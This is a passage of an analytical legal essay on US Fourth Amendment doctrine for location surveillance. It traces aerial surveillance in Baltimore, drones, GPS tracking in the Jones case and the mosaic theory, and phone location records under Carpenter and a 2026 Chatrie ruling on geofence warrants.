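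The plaintiffs also cited a study of phone location records from about 1.5 million people, in which four points chosen at random were enough to single out 95 percent of them. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because someone still has to connect the singled-out record with a name. But detectives are good at making such connections, and they start from a crime scene, which narrows the possibilities.

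According to the audit, analysts in one case watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked the people who came and went. In another, they reported a vehicle's movements over three days, including eleven stops and the driver's meetings with other people. The police had told the courts that the program could not track anyone over several days. They later explained that they had meant it could not do so continuously.

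### The ruling and the dissent

Several community advocates sued in April 2020, just before the planes took off. One of them, Erricka Bridgeford, visited the scenes of shootings as soon as she could, so she was more likely than most residents to appear in the files. A trial judge refused to stop the program because he thought that anonymous dots, with a gap every night, could show only short trips. A three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states, agreed. The full court of fifteen judges then reversed by eight votes to seven, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*.

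Chief Judge Roger Gregory wrote for the majority that police conduct a search when they access the images without a warrant. He relied on the Supreme Court's decisions about a GPS tracker in *United States v. Jones* (2012) and phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which recognized that people can expect privacy in the whole of their movements even if they have none in a single trip. He compared the program to putting an ankle monitor on everyone in the city. Police could choose a suspect after the fact and look back over at least six weeks of images. The gaps at night did not change his conclusion, because the records in the earlier cases also had gaps and people mostly move around by day.

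Gregory treated the use of aircraft as incidental when he distinguished Ciraolo's case and its successors. He wrote that those cases concerned single operations against particular targets, whereas the Baltimore plaintiffs objected to a database that let police retrace everyone's movements, not to what any one picture showed. Under this reasoning, an officer in a plane can still look down without a warrant, but a city cannot photograph everybody every second and consult the archive later.

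Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, in the main dissent, thought the majority had ignored the Supreme Court's decisions. If police may photograph the area around a home from 1,000 feet, he asked, how could recording people as featureless dots on public streets violate their privacy? He stressed that analysts could not see inside buildings or tell whether a person coming out was the one who had gone in, and that they needed hours to reconstruct a couple of hours of someone's movements. He compared the program to drunk-driving checkpoints, where the Supreme Court allows police to stop drivers they have no individual reason to suspect. Baltimore had recorded 335 murders in 2020, and he thought its elected officials deserved room to experiment. He also warned that cities might turn to more intrusive tools, such as Chicago's network of at least 35,000 street cameras, which can zoom in and follow a car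 by its license plate.

The audit supports the majority on what the system could do, although Gregory said he did not rely on it because it was not part of the trial record. The three-day report on the driver is hard to reconcile with a system limited to short trips. Wilkinson's point about labor is stronger. The contractor needed 15 to 25 analysts to follow dots by hand, so labor remained a practical limit. But it limited only how many people police could trace, and they could collect the pictures without choosing whom to follow. The limit would also weaken if software could follow the dots.

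Wilkinson's procedural objections were stronger. The trial judge had only a few weeks and fewer than a hundred pages of evidence, and the program had ended by the time the full court ruled. The planes had made their last flight in October 2020, a new mayor who opposed them had taken office in December, and the city had canceled the contract and deleted all but 14.2 percent of the images. Gregory answered that the police could still consult the remaining images, which concerned about 200 criminal cases. The Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All* counts six opinions, including one in which Judge Paul Niemeyer called the decision "the most stunning example of judicial overreach" he had seen in 31 years on the court.

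The flights stopped when the six-month pilot ended. Before the judges ruled, the city, under a new mayor who opposed the flights, decided not to renew them. Residents could take part in that decision because they knew about the program. In 2016 they could not vote on the flights or sue over them until reporters revealed them. An announcement is therefore a useful replacement for a cue, but only for the public as a whole. It did not tell Bridgeford whether a plane was recording her on a given afternoon, and she could have avoided being recorded only by staying indoors.

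### Drones

Drones come close to the machine that Brennan imagined, though none of the Supreme Court's three decisions on aircraft involved one. They cost far less than helicopters and can hover outside a window, and many are hard to hear over city noise when they fly a few hundred feet up. At least sixteen states, including Florida, Texas and Virginia, require police to get a warrant before using drones for surveillance, usually with exceptions such as emergencies.

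In *Dircks v. Indiana Department of Child Services* (2022), a family alleged that a local fire department had flown a drone over their property and looked at every window of the house and outbuildings. A federal judge in Indiana found their Fourth Amendment claim plausible. She declined to treat the drone like the planes and helicopters of the 1980s, because drones can fly lower and enter intimate spaces where people reasonably expect privacy. The operator had also allegedly broken federal and state law by flying the drone out of his sight, so even White's test, which required a lawful flight, would not have protected the officials.

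A Michigan township hired a drone operator to photograph a couple's land, to show that they were storing junk in breach of a zoning agreement. In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon* (2024), the state's supreme court did not decide whether taking the pictures was an illegal search. It held that the township could use them in its civil case even if it was. A right against drone surveillance protects homeowners much less if officials can use the pictures anyway.

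O'Connor's test could make matters worse for homeowners. In 1989 few private aircraft flew over houses at 400 feet, and she left room for Americans to prove it. Federal rules now generally let small drones fly up to that height, and hobbyists, real estate agents and roof inspectors fly them with cameras. As more people buy drones, police can more easily argue that the public regularly flies there. A homeowner could answer, as Powell did about airline passengers, that a roof inspector next door is not studying her yard, but she would have to win that argument about a drone she may never have seen or heard.

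## The GPS tracker on Antoine Jones's car and the mosaic theory

Police flights over back yards lasted minutes, but following a person takes hours or days. Officers used to do it in cars, and they had to stay close enough to see him and far enough back that he didn't see them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983) concerned a beeper, a small radio transmitter that made this easier. Officers with a receiver could tell from a few miles away which direction its signal came from.

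The chemical company 3M told a Minnesota narcotics investigator that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Officers found that he was now buying similar chemicals in Minneapolis. With the supplier's consent, they hid a beeper in a five-gallon drum of chloroform, which Armstrong bought. They followed the drum to the house of Darryl Petschen, who drove it east into Wisconsin. When Petschen began making evasive maneuvers, the officers gave up the visual pursuit, and they also lost the beeper's signal. About an hour later, a helicopter with a receiver found the signal near Leroy Knotts's secluded cabin, about 100 miles from Minneapolis. After watching the cabin on and off for three days, officers got a warrant and found a drug laboratory inside.

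All nine justices ruled for the government, five of them in an opinion by Justice William Rehnquist. He applied the public exposure rule, reasoning that by driving on public roads, Petschen had "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" where he was going, and that a police car could have followed him all the way to the cabin. Rehnquist compared the beeper to a searchlight. He admitted that officers using only their eyes had failed to find the cabin, but he thought this made no constitutional difference.

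The difference between being followed by cars and being tracked by a transmitter mattered a great deal to Petschen. His maneuvers suggest that he noticed or at least suspected the cars behind him, and he shook them off by acting on that cue. He had no cue that the drum in his car was transmitting.

Knotts's lawyer warned that a ruling for the government would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. Rehnquist replied that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, there would be enough time then to decide whether different principles applied. He did not explain whether a dragnet meant watching many people or watching one person for a long time. In 1983 neither was likely, because officers had to drive within range of a beeper to track it.

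### Twenty-eight days under a Jeep

Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C. In 2004 the FBI and the city's police began investigating him for drug trafficking. They watched the club, aimed a camera at its front door and tapped his phone. Following him was harder. An agent later testified that "physical surveillance is actually hard, you know," because suspects may notice that the same vehicle is always around. The agents therefore chose to use a GPS tracker.

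A judge gave agents a warrant to install a GPS tracker on the Jeep that Antoine Jones drove. The warrant required them to install it within ten days and inside the District of Columbia. They attached it to the Jeep's underside on the eleventh day, in a public parking lot in Maryland. For the next 28 days it sent the Jeep's position, accurate to within 50 to 100 feet, to a government computer over the cellular network. Agents needed to return to the Jeep only once, to change the battery. The tracker produced more than 2,000 pages of data.

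Because the agents had broken the terms of the warrant, the government argued that they had never needed one, since Knotts's case had settled that drivers have no privacy in their movements on public roads. The trial judge largely agreed and excluded only the data recorded while the Jeep was in the garage next to Jones's home. Police had found $850,000 in cash and 97 kilograms of cocaine at a house in Maryland, and prosecutors tied Jones to it by matching the tracker's data to his phone calls. For instance, he would tell an associate that he was on his way, and the data would soon show the Jeep at the house. One jury failed to agree on the conspiracy charge, but a second convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

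### The appeals court's reasoning

Jones appealed together with Lawrence Maynard, who managed the club. In *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld Maynard's conviction and reversed Jones's. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that Knotts's case covered only a single trip from one place to another. He read Rehnquist's remark about dragnets as leaving open the question of prolonged surveillance of one person, because Knotts's lawyer had warned of such surveillance. Three other federal appeals courts had read the remark as referring to mass surveillance.

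The government argued that Jones had exposed a month of his movements to the public, because officers could lawfully have followed him everywhere on public roads. Ginsburg answered that the test is what a reasonable person expects others might actually do, regardless of what they may lawfully do. He relied partly on Justice O'Connor's opinion about the helicopter over Michael Riley's greenhouse, which depended on how often the public flew there. He also cited *Bond v. United States* (2000), in which a Border Patrol agent had squeezed a bus passenger's soft bag and felt a brick of drugs. Passengers expect others to move their bags, but not to feel them for their contents. Similarly, a stranger might see Jones on one trip, but the chance that any stranger would see all his trips for a month was "essentially nil".

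That left the possibility that Jones had exposed the whole month by exposing each trip. Ginsburg rejected it because a month of trips can reveal things that no single trip does. A woman's visit to a gynecologist reveals little about her, but a visit to a baby supply store a few weeks later gives it a different meaning. The places a person stops visiting can also be informative. Ginsburg cited a 1989 decision in which the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold people's rap sheets, even though the arrests and convictions listed in them were public record. He also quoted Judge Breitel, who had argued in Ralph Nader's suit against General Motors that people expect their separate public acts to remain "disconnected and anonymous".

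The prosecution itself had supplied good evidence that the whole record revealed more than single trips. In his opening statement the prosecutor promised jurors that they would see a pattern in the Jeep's movements "over and over again", and the judges found the rest of the evidence linking Jones to the conspiracy weak. But this shows only that a month of data was useful against Jones. Whether the police needed a warrant to collect it depends on further steps, which Ginsburg spread over several pages. Written out in order, they are roughly these:

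1. Police conduct a search when they learn something that a person reasonably expects to keep private and has not exposed to the public.
2. A person exposes to the public only what he should expect others might actually observe.
3. Strangers may observe any one of his trips, but it is extremely unlikely that anyone will observe all of them over a month.
4. The full record reveals habits, relationships and other facts that no single trip reveals, so he does not expose those facts by making each trip in public.
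5. He expects that nobody is keeping such a record, and society accepts that expectation as reasonable.
6. Police who compile the record therefore conduct a search, even though watching any one trip would not be a search.

This argument applies the mosaic theory to one driver. Premises 3 and 4 are mostly claims of fact. The theory's critics have the most room to disagree with premises 2 and 5, which are judgments about what the law should protect.

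### A name from the intelligence agencies

The name "mosaic theory" comes from cases in which the government wanted to keep its own secrets. In 1972 a federal appeals court barred Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, from publishing classified information about the agency. The judges reasoned that an item that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to a reader who knows many other items. Agencies soon made the same argument against releasing records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government files. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of universities that had taken part in its research on controlling human behavior, because a knowledgeable observer might use them to identify the individual researchers. Ginsburg quoted that decision's statement that a detail may appear "of great moment to one who has a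 broad view".

The government had often won cases with the argument he was now using against it. The legal scholar David Pozen could find only one freedom-of-information case in over thirty years in which a court had rejected the argument. This record gives the theory limited support, because judges in those cases usually deferred to the agency's opinion of what an adversary could piece together. In a criminal case, judges have the harder task of deciding for themselves when the pieces add up to something private.

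### Adding up zeros

The government asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and a majority of the judges declined. Chief Judge David Sentelle and three colleagues dissented from the order, *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010). He argued that under the *Knotts* case a driver's expectation of privacy in each movement on the highway is zero, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero".

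Sentelle's arithmetic works only if the privacy of a month of travel is the sum of the privacy of each trip, which he needed to prove. Ginsburg had denied this, citing the psychologist Kurt Koffka's point that a whole is something different from the sum of its parts. Similarly, a diary reveals things about its writer even though the individual letters in it reveal nothing.

Sentelle had two better points. He argued that Jones's movements were just as public even though no single person saw them all, which directly challenges premise 2. He also saw no difference in principle between a month of GPS data and a month of notes by officers who had followed Jones by car. If compiling the record is the search, those officers conduct one too, yet police had long assumed that they could watch a suspect for as long as they liked.

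Ginsburg had tried to avoid this difficulty by leaving the question of prolonged visual surveillance undecided. He pointed out that the government could not name one example of such surveillance that his ruling would affect. Watching someone continuously for a week would take several officers, whereas another week of GPS tracking costs almost nothing. That is a reasonable answer for a court deciding one case, but it means the theory, as Ginsburg applied it, relies on the expense of visual surveillance to keep the hardest question from coming up.

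### Three opinions in the Supreme Court

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government had conducted a search. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five, reasoned that the agents had physically intruded on a car, one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects, to obtain information. He therefore found it unnecessary to decide what privacy a driver can expect. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, one of the dissenters in the appeals court, had suggested this narrower ground. Scalia distinguished Knotts's case because the officers there had put the beeper in the drum with the supplier's consent, before anyone in the conspiracy owned it. He wrote that the test from *Katz* had added to the older protection of property rather than replacing it.

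Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought Scalia had given too much importance to a small object that did not affect how the Jeep ran. He argued that under Scalia's rule, agents who attach a tracker for a few minutes conduct a search, but agents who follow the same car for weeks in unmarked vehicles do not. If the government persuaded manufacturers to build a tracker into every car, the rule would not protect drivers. Alito also mocked the idea of deciding the case by 18th-century standards, imagining in a footnote a very tiny constable hiding in a coach for weeks to monitor its owner.

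Alito, joined by three other justices, asked instead whether four weeks of monitoring had violated Jones's reasonable expectations of privacy. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Tracking a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, which the police could have justified only in an unusually important investigation. People therefore expected that the police would not, and mostly could not, secretly record a car's every movement for so long. Short-term monitoring on public streets was consistent with society's expectations of privacy, but longer monitoring "in investigations of most offenses" was not. Alito declined to say exactly when the tracking had become a search, because the agents had "surely" crossed the line before the fourth week ended.

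He acknowledged that a test based on expectations is weak because technology can change them, and people who dislike a loss of privacy may eventually accept it as inevitable. He thought legislatures were better placed than courts to draw the lines, but Congress and most states had passed no law on police use of GPS.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave Scalia's opinion its fifth vote and also wrote separately. She agreed with Alito about long-term monitoring but had doubts about short-term monitoring too, since even a brief GPS record can include a trip to a psychiatrist, a mosque or a criminal defense lawyer, and the government can store the records and search them years later. She stressed that GPS tracking is cheap and, by design, secret, so it evades two ordinary checks on the police, "limited police resources and community hostility". She was quoting a 2004 decision about police roadblocks.

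The two checks in that phrase correspond closely to practical limits and social cues. Limited resources force the police to choose whom to follow. Community hostility can restrain them only if people know what the police are doing, as Baltimore residents did when the police announced their second program of flights. Alito's account covers only the first check. A court following him would have trouble finding that a cheap, secret and brief method is a search, while Sotomayor left open the possibility that it is.

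Sotomayor and the four justices in Alito's concurrence had therefore accepted something like premises 3 to 5, at least for long periods, although none of them used the word mosaic. Their five votes did not make this a holding, because the Court decided the case on Scalia's ground. The law review article *A Shattered Looking Glass* calls the ruling a "landmark non-decision".

### The price of 672 hours

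Alito relied on the expense of following a car but gave no figures. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that an FBI agent costs about $50 an hour, including benefits. Covertly following a car through a city takes about five cars, placed so that one of them can pick up the target whichever way it turns. With one agent in each car and running costs of about $5 an hour per car, the total is $275 an hour.

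At $275 an hour, covertly pursuing Jones for all 672 hours of the 28 days would have cost $184,800. For the GPS tracker, Bankston and Soltani counted two agents for an hour to install it, two for an hour to remove it and a $40 monthly service fee. That comes to $240, or about 36 cents an hour, so covert pursuit would have cost 770 times as much. Both figures cover only collecting the locations, not equipment or the time agents spend studying the results.

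The beeper's cost fell in between. It still took two agents in a car, and 28 days of tracking cost $70,760, well over a third of the cost of the five-car pursuit. Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb: if a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it, police who use it violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. GPS tracking falls well below that threshold and beeper tracking does not, which matches the different outcomes in Jones and Knotts. Their proposal builds on Surden's idea that high costs can work like legal rights, and uses the law to replace a cost that technology has removed.

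For shorter periods, the rule gives results quite unlike Alito's. On these estimates, GPS costs $240 for any period up to a month, while a beeper costs $200 plus about $105 an hour. Bankston and Soltani regard the beeper as the right comparison because it was the previous generation of technology, and GPS becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper after roughly 21 hours. Tracking a car by GPS for a single day would then be a search, but tracking a trip of a few hours like Petschen's would not. This line is much clearer than "before the 4-week mark", and it protects people much sooner.

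But the comparison with the previous generation is also a weakness. Successive improvements that each made surveillance five times cheaper would never trigger the rule, although three of them together would make it 125 times cheaper. Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary and present cost as one consideration among several. The rule also ignores whether surveillance is hidden, which is half of Sotomayor's concern, so it would treat a cheap camera with a large sign under it the same as a cheap hidden one.

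Their figures are more persuasive for tracking large numbers of people. When the Court ruled on Jones's case, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following 3,000 cars with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, even without relief shifts, and the bureau had only 13,785 in 2013. At the oral argument, Chief Justice John Roberts had asked whether the government's theory, as its lawyer presented it, would let agents track the justices' cars for a month. Tracking all nine by GPS would have cost about $2,160, far less than using pursuit cars.

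### How few points single out one person

The study of phone records that the Baltimore plaintiffs cited bears on the theory's fourth premise. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analyzed fifteen months of data on 1.5 million people in a small European country. The data gave the hour and the nearest antenna each time someone used a phone. The researchers drew random points from one person's records and counted how many other people's records contained the same points. Two points were enough to single out more than half of the people, and four, as the plaintiffs had noted, almost all of them. Blurring the data with longer time windows and larger areas did surprisingly little to prevent this.

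This is strong evidence that a few ordinary sightings can together reveal what none of them reveals alone, in this case which of 1.5 million records belongs to the person seen. Thousands of people may pass an antenna in a given hour, but very few of them are also near the same three other antennas at the same three other times. The finding is weaker evidence for the theory's claim about habits and relationships, which the researchers did not test. It also has little bearing on Jones himself, since the agents knew whose Jeep they were tracking. It matters most when police start with a large collection of records and search it for a person.

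The finding that four location points can be enough to single a person out also fits awkwardly with the mosaic theory's emphasis on long periods, because a person can leave four points in an afternoon. If being singled out is the harm, it happens long before the fourth week, and the evidence supports Sotomayor's concern about short-term monitoring better than Alito's distinction between short-term and longer-term monitoring.

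### Kerr's objections

On the day of Ginsburg's ruling, the widely read law blog The Volokh Conspiracy published *D.C. Circuit Introduces "Mosaic Theory" Of Fourth Amendment*, which called the ruling potentially revolutionary. Orin Kerr, a law professor who regularly wrote for the blog, became the theory's best-known critic. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) argued that judges had always considered police actions one step at a time, asking whether each was a search. Under the mosaic theory, a series of steps can be a search even if no single step is, and Kerr thought this would force courts to answer many new questions.

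Judges applying the mosaic theory would have to decide which observations to group together. In Jones's case, the police used a tracker, a camera, a wiretap and in-person observation, and it is unclear whether all four belong in one mosaic. In *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment to Disclosure*, Kerr discussed a request to Brooklyn judge James Orenstein for the past locations of two phones used by the same suspect. A judge could treat the records as two short periods of surveillance or combine them into one long period.

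Judges would also have to decide how long is too long. Scalia challenged Alito's answer by asking about two days of monitoring for a suspected seller of stolen electronics and six months for a suspected terrorist. He added that no precedent made the crime under investigation relevant to whether a search had occurred. Alito wrote that police who are unsure can always seek a warrant. That helps when they already have probable cause, as the agents in Jones's case did, but it helps less early in an investigation, when police often follow people because they do not yet have probable cause.

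The mosaic theory also makes it hard to choose a remedy. If four weeks of tracking is a search and one day is not, a court has to decide what to do with the first day's data. If it excludes everything, evidence that an officer collected lawfully on Monday becomes inadmissible because the officer kept tracking until the end of the month. If it excludes only the data collected after the tracking became a search, police can track up to that point without risk, once courts have settled where it is.

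Defenders of the theory have mostly conceded these problems. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called Kerr's objections forceful but held that courts would need some version of the theory to keep the Fourth Amendment's practical guarantees, much as they had needed to look beyond property in the 20th century. According to Bankston and Soltani, the legal scholars David Gray and Danielle Citron would avoid counting days by requiring a warrant for any technology that *can* support broad and indiscriminate surveillance, however briefly police use it.

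The objection about duration seems to me the weakest of the three, since the Supreme Court sets numerical limits elsewhere. In 1991, for example, it held that police who arrest someone without a warrant must generally get a judge's review of probable cause within 48 hours, a limit the Constitution doesn't mention. The grouping problem is harder, because a numerical limit wouldn't solve it and police decide for themselves how to divide up an investigation.

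### Equilibrium adjustment

Kerr shared the concern behind the theory but wanted courts to address it differently. Kerr (2011) had argued in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that the Supreme Court responds to new technology by restoring the earlier balance between the police and the people they investigate. The Court tightens the rules when technology gives the police more power, as it did after they aimed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house, and loosens them when technology helps criminals. Since 1925, it has let police search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause, partly because the car could be driven away before they get one.

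On this approach, a court can decide for every case at once whether turning on a GPS tracker is a search. If it is, police need a warrant from the first minute, and courts don't have to count days or group observations. Police would then need a warrant to track even a single short trip, although the decision in Knotts's case allowed officers to follow such a trip with a beeper without one. Courts would have to distinguish the two devices or overrule that decision.

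Christopher Slobogin (2011), a law professor at Vanderbilt University, objected that the theory is essentially originalism because it measures every change against a hypothetical "Year Zero". Originalism is the method of reading the Constitution as people understood it when they adopted it. Slobogin also thought that most of Kerr's examples did little to prove that the Court works this way. Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that the starting point need not be 1791, because a court can compare police power with what it was just before the technology in question arrived.

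That answers the charge of originalism but makes timing important. Devices can spread for years before a court rules on them, as police helicopters had before Riley's case, and by then the increased power may look like the status quo. Paul Ohm, another legal scholar, proposed using statistics to make the comparison stricter. He suggested, while admitting the idea was unorthodox, that police should take about as long to solve a crime today as they did in the past. Many victims of crime would find that hard to accept. Kerr's approach requires judges to agree on what the old balance was, while the mosaic theory requires them to agree on when a collection becomes revealing.

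### What the ruling changed

According to Bankston and Soltani, the ruling immediately forced the FBI to get warrants for its 3,000 GPS trackers or turn them off, and in many cases the FBI went back to following people with teams of six to eight agents. Where agents had no warrant, the old practical limit on surveillance returned for a while.

The mosaic theory had a more mixed reception in the courts. The Fourth Circuit relied on its reasoning when it ruled against Baltimore's aerial surveillance program in 2021, but Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, notes that some lower courts had accepted the theory while others had rejected it. Cases about police cameras outside suspects' homes show the disagreement. In 2018, a federal judge in Wisconsin found that police had not conducted a search when a camera on a neighboring property watched a man's back yard,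 because the camera did not follow him anywhere. The next year, a federal judge in Massachusetts found that a camera on a utility pole, which could zoom in on license plates and kept a searchable record, had captured what amounted to a mosaic of a woman's life at home. An appeals court later reversed the order excluding that evidence, with its judges split three to three on whether the police had conducted a search.

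Jones gained little from the theory. When his case returned to the trial court, prosecutors asked to replace the tracker's data with location records from his cell phone company, which they had obtained without a probable-cause warrant. Nobody had touched his car to get them, so Scalia's trespass rule did not apply, and in late 2012 the judge let prosecutors use them. Another jury failed to reach a verdict, and in 2013 Jones pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years. The Supreme Court did not take up such records until *Carpenter* in 2018, and it returned to location data in *Chatrie* in 2026.

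## Phone location records and license plate cameras after the Chatrie ruling of 2026

Before police could track Antoine Jones's Jeep by GPS, they had to suspect him, and an agent had to reach the car to attach the tracker. Phone companies unintentionally removed both steps. A phone connects to nearby cell sites throughout the day, and the carrier stores the time and place of each connection for its own purposes, such as finding weak spots in its network. Police can ask for these records months later. Two U.S. Supreme Court rulings, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), limit what they can get without a warrant.

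Detectives investigating a string of robberies of Radio Shack stores suspected Timothy Carpenter and, without a warrant, had his carriers hand over his phone's location records. They received 12,898 locations covering up to 127 days, an average of 101 a day. Each placed his phone only within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, but that was enough to put him near the robberies. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that the police had conducted a search. He relied on Jones's case, in which five justices had supported privacy in the whole of a person's movements. He thought phone records were a greater threat to privacy than a GPS tracker on a car, because people get out of their cars but carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. Carriers also keep records on everyone, so police can trace where a person went at a time when nobody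 suspected him.

The government had relied mainly on the *third-party doctrine*, the rule that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Court had adopted it in two cases in the 1970s, one about a depositor's checks and deposit slips and the other about the phone numbers a man dialed. In both, the justices reasoned that the customer had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on. Roberts declined to extend the doctrine to phone locations. He wrote that they reveal far more, and that people do not really choose to share them when they can hardly live without a phone. He called the ruling narrow, since it covered seven days of records or more and left open whether police could get a shorter period without a warrant.

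### Nineteen phones near a credit union

The police began with a suspect in Carpenter's case, but with only a place in Okello Chatrie's. At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. Witnesses and camera footage indicated that he had been talking on a phone as he approached, but the police could not learn anything more. On June 14 they obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside a boundary on a map at a particular time.

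Google was the obvious company to ask. Its Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and could even estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had turned it on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It had worked out a procedure with law enforcement, which the Virginia warrant followed:

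1. Google produced, without names, the locations of every phone it had logged within 150 meters of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. There were 19 users.
2. Officers chose nine of them, and Google produced their movements from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., including wherever they had gone outside the circle.
3. Officers chose three of the nine, and Google supplied their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

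Chatrie was one of the three users. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it. The warrant gave hardly any guidance on how to choose among users, beyond a statement that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list". The officers had asked for the fuller data on all 19 users, and reduced their request only because Google insisted. Of the nine users whose fuller data they received, three had traveled to or from private homes, a school or a hospital.

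None of the 19 could have had a cue that the police were watching, because the police drew the circle 25 days after everyone had left the area.

The trial judge found the warrant plainly invalid but admitted the evidence under the *good-faith exception*, which lets prosecutors use evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant later found defective. A Fourth Circuit panel decided that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the data, which covered only two hours. The full court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search and upheld his conviction in one sentence.

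### Why two hours were enough

On June 29, 2026, six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, reasoned that everything that had troubled Roberts about Carpenter's records applied at least as strongly to Location History. The government hardly disputed this. It mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to matter, so the police should be able to obtain some number of hours without a warrant, just as they had followed Darryl Petschen's drum of chloroform for hours with a beeper.

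Kagan answered that even a two-hour record can be very private, depending on which two hours it covers. She cited examples from Justice Sotomayor's opinion in the Jones case, such as a trip to a psychiatrist or a by-the-hour motel. Location History also lets police choose such a place, or a gun show or political rally, and see who was there. She added that Fourth Amendment protection had never depended on the size of the intrusion. The FBI had only 18 minutes of recordings in the Katz case, and an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

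Kagan's strongest answer was that Google had logged everything, so the police could wait until they knew which two hours they wanted. Under those conditions, she wrote, a short time span was "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit". A grace period would also have raised questions like those Orin Kerr had put to defenders of the mosaic theory. If police had a six-hour grace period, Kagan asked, could they request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would state and federal investigators each get their own six hours?

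The government's lawyer conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know in advance what surveillance will turn up, so whether it counts as a search cannot depend on the results.

She found that Leroy Knotts's case did not apply because Justice Rehnquist had ruled only on a rudimentary beeper. The driver in that case, Petschen, had also been on public roads, whereas a phone keeps transmitting its location when its owner is at home.

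### A setting that users had to turn on

Google kept Location History only for people who had switched it on, and the government stressed that about two-thirds of Google's account holders had not. It argued that users who switched it on gave Google their locations voluntarily. Kagan noted that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service, but did not mention in the prompt how often it would log their locations or how the government might get the data. She also thought the argument would cover far too much, because sending an email or saving a photo on a phone also takes a deliberate step and leaves private material on a company's servers. She wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

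The justices sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, which depends on whether it was specific enough, and supported by probable cause, at each of the three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because officers picked people for closer scrutiny without going back to a judge. The Fourth Circuit can also reconsider the good-faith exception. If it applies the exception again, Chatrie, like Jones, will have gained little from his victory.

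Geofence warrants had already stopped working with Google by the time of the Chatrie ruling. In July 2025 the company moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it now says it cannot answer such warrants for that data. This engineering decision restored a practical limit on surveillance almost a year before the Court set a legal one, but a later engineering decision could remove the practical limit.

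### Gorsuch, Alito and Barrett

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wanted to abandon the reasonable expectation of privacy test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text. He asked instead whether the police had searched Chatrie's "effects", a word that meant personal property in the 18th century. Google's terms called the data "your information" and let users edit, export and delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. In his view, Chatrie still owned the data after leaving it with Google, just as a driver who gives a valet his keys still owns the car. This approach doesn't require courts to count hours of tracking. But it would probably do little to protect a driver whom the police photograph on the street, because she doesn't own their pictures.

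Gorsuch also asked why tracking a man by phone for an hour or two invades his privacy when an officer is allowed to follow him for just as long. Kagan's point about the database is the best available answer. An officer has to choose which two hours to follow the man before knowing what will happen in them, and the man might notice him.

Justice Alito dissented, although Kagan had repeatedly quoted his opinion in Jones's case. He thought the Court should not have taken the case, since the good-faith exception would almost certainly keep Chatrie in prison and Google's change had made the procedure obsolete. Justice Clarence Thomas joined that part. On the merits, Alito considered Chatrie's claim much weaker than Carpenter's because the data covered two hours, the circle centered on a public business and most account holders managed without the service. This view was consistent with his opinion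 in Jones's case. He warned that the majority had given no clear way to distinguish phone locations from bank records, Amazon purchases or Google searches, which can be just as revealing. The criticism is fair, and lower courts will have to address it.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with most of Alito's discussion of the merits but wrote separately that she did not object to the *Carpenter* decision. She thought Chatrie should lose because the data concerned his public movements and he had disclosed it voluntarily.

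### What is left of the mosaic theory

Under Judge Ginsburg's and Justice Alito's versions of the mosaic theory, tracking became a search once it had gone on long enough. Kagan removed that threshold for phone location records. Police now need a warrant for two hours of records and, by her reasoning, for even two minutes. For these records, at least, judges no longer have to decide when the tracking became a search or what to do with evidence gathered before then.

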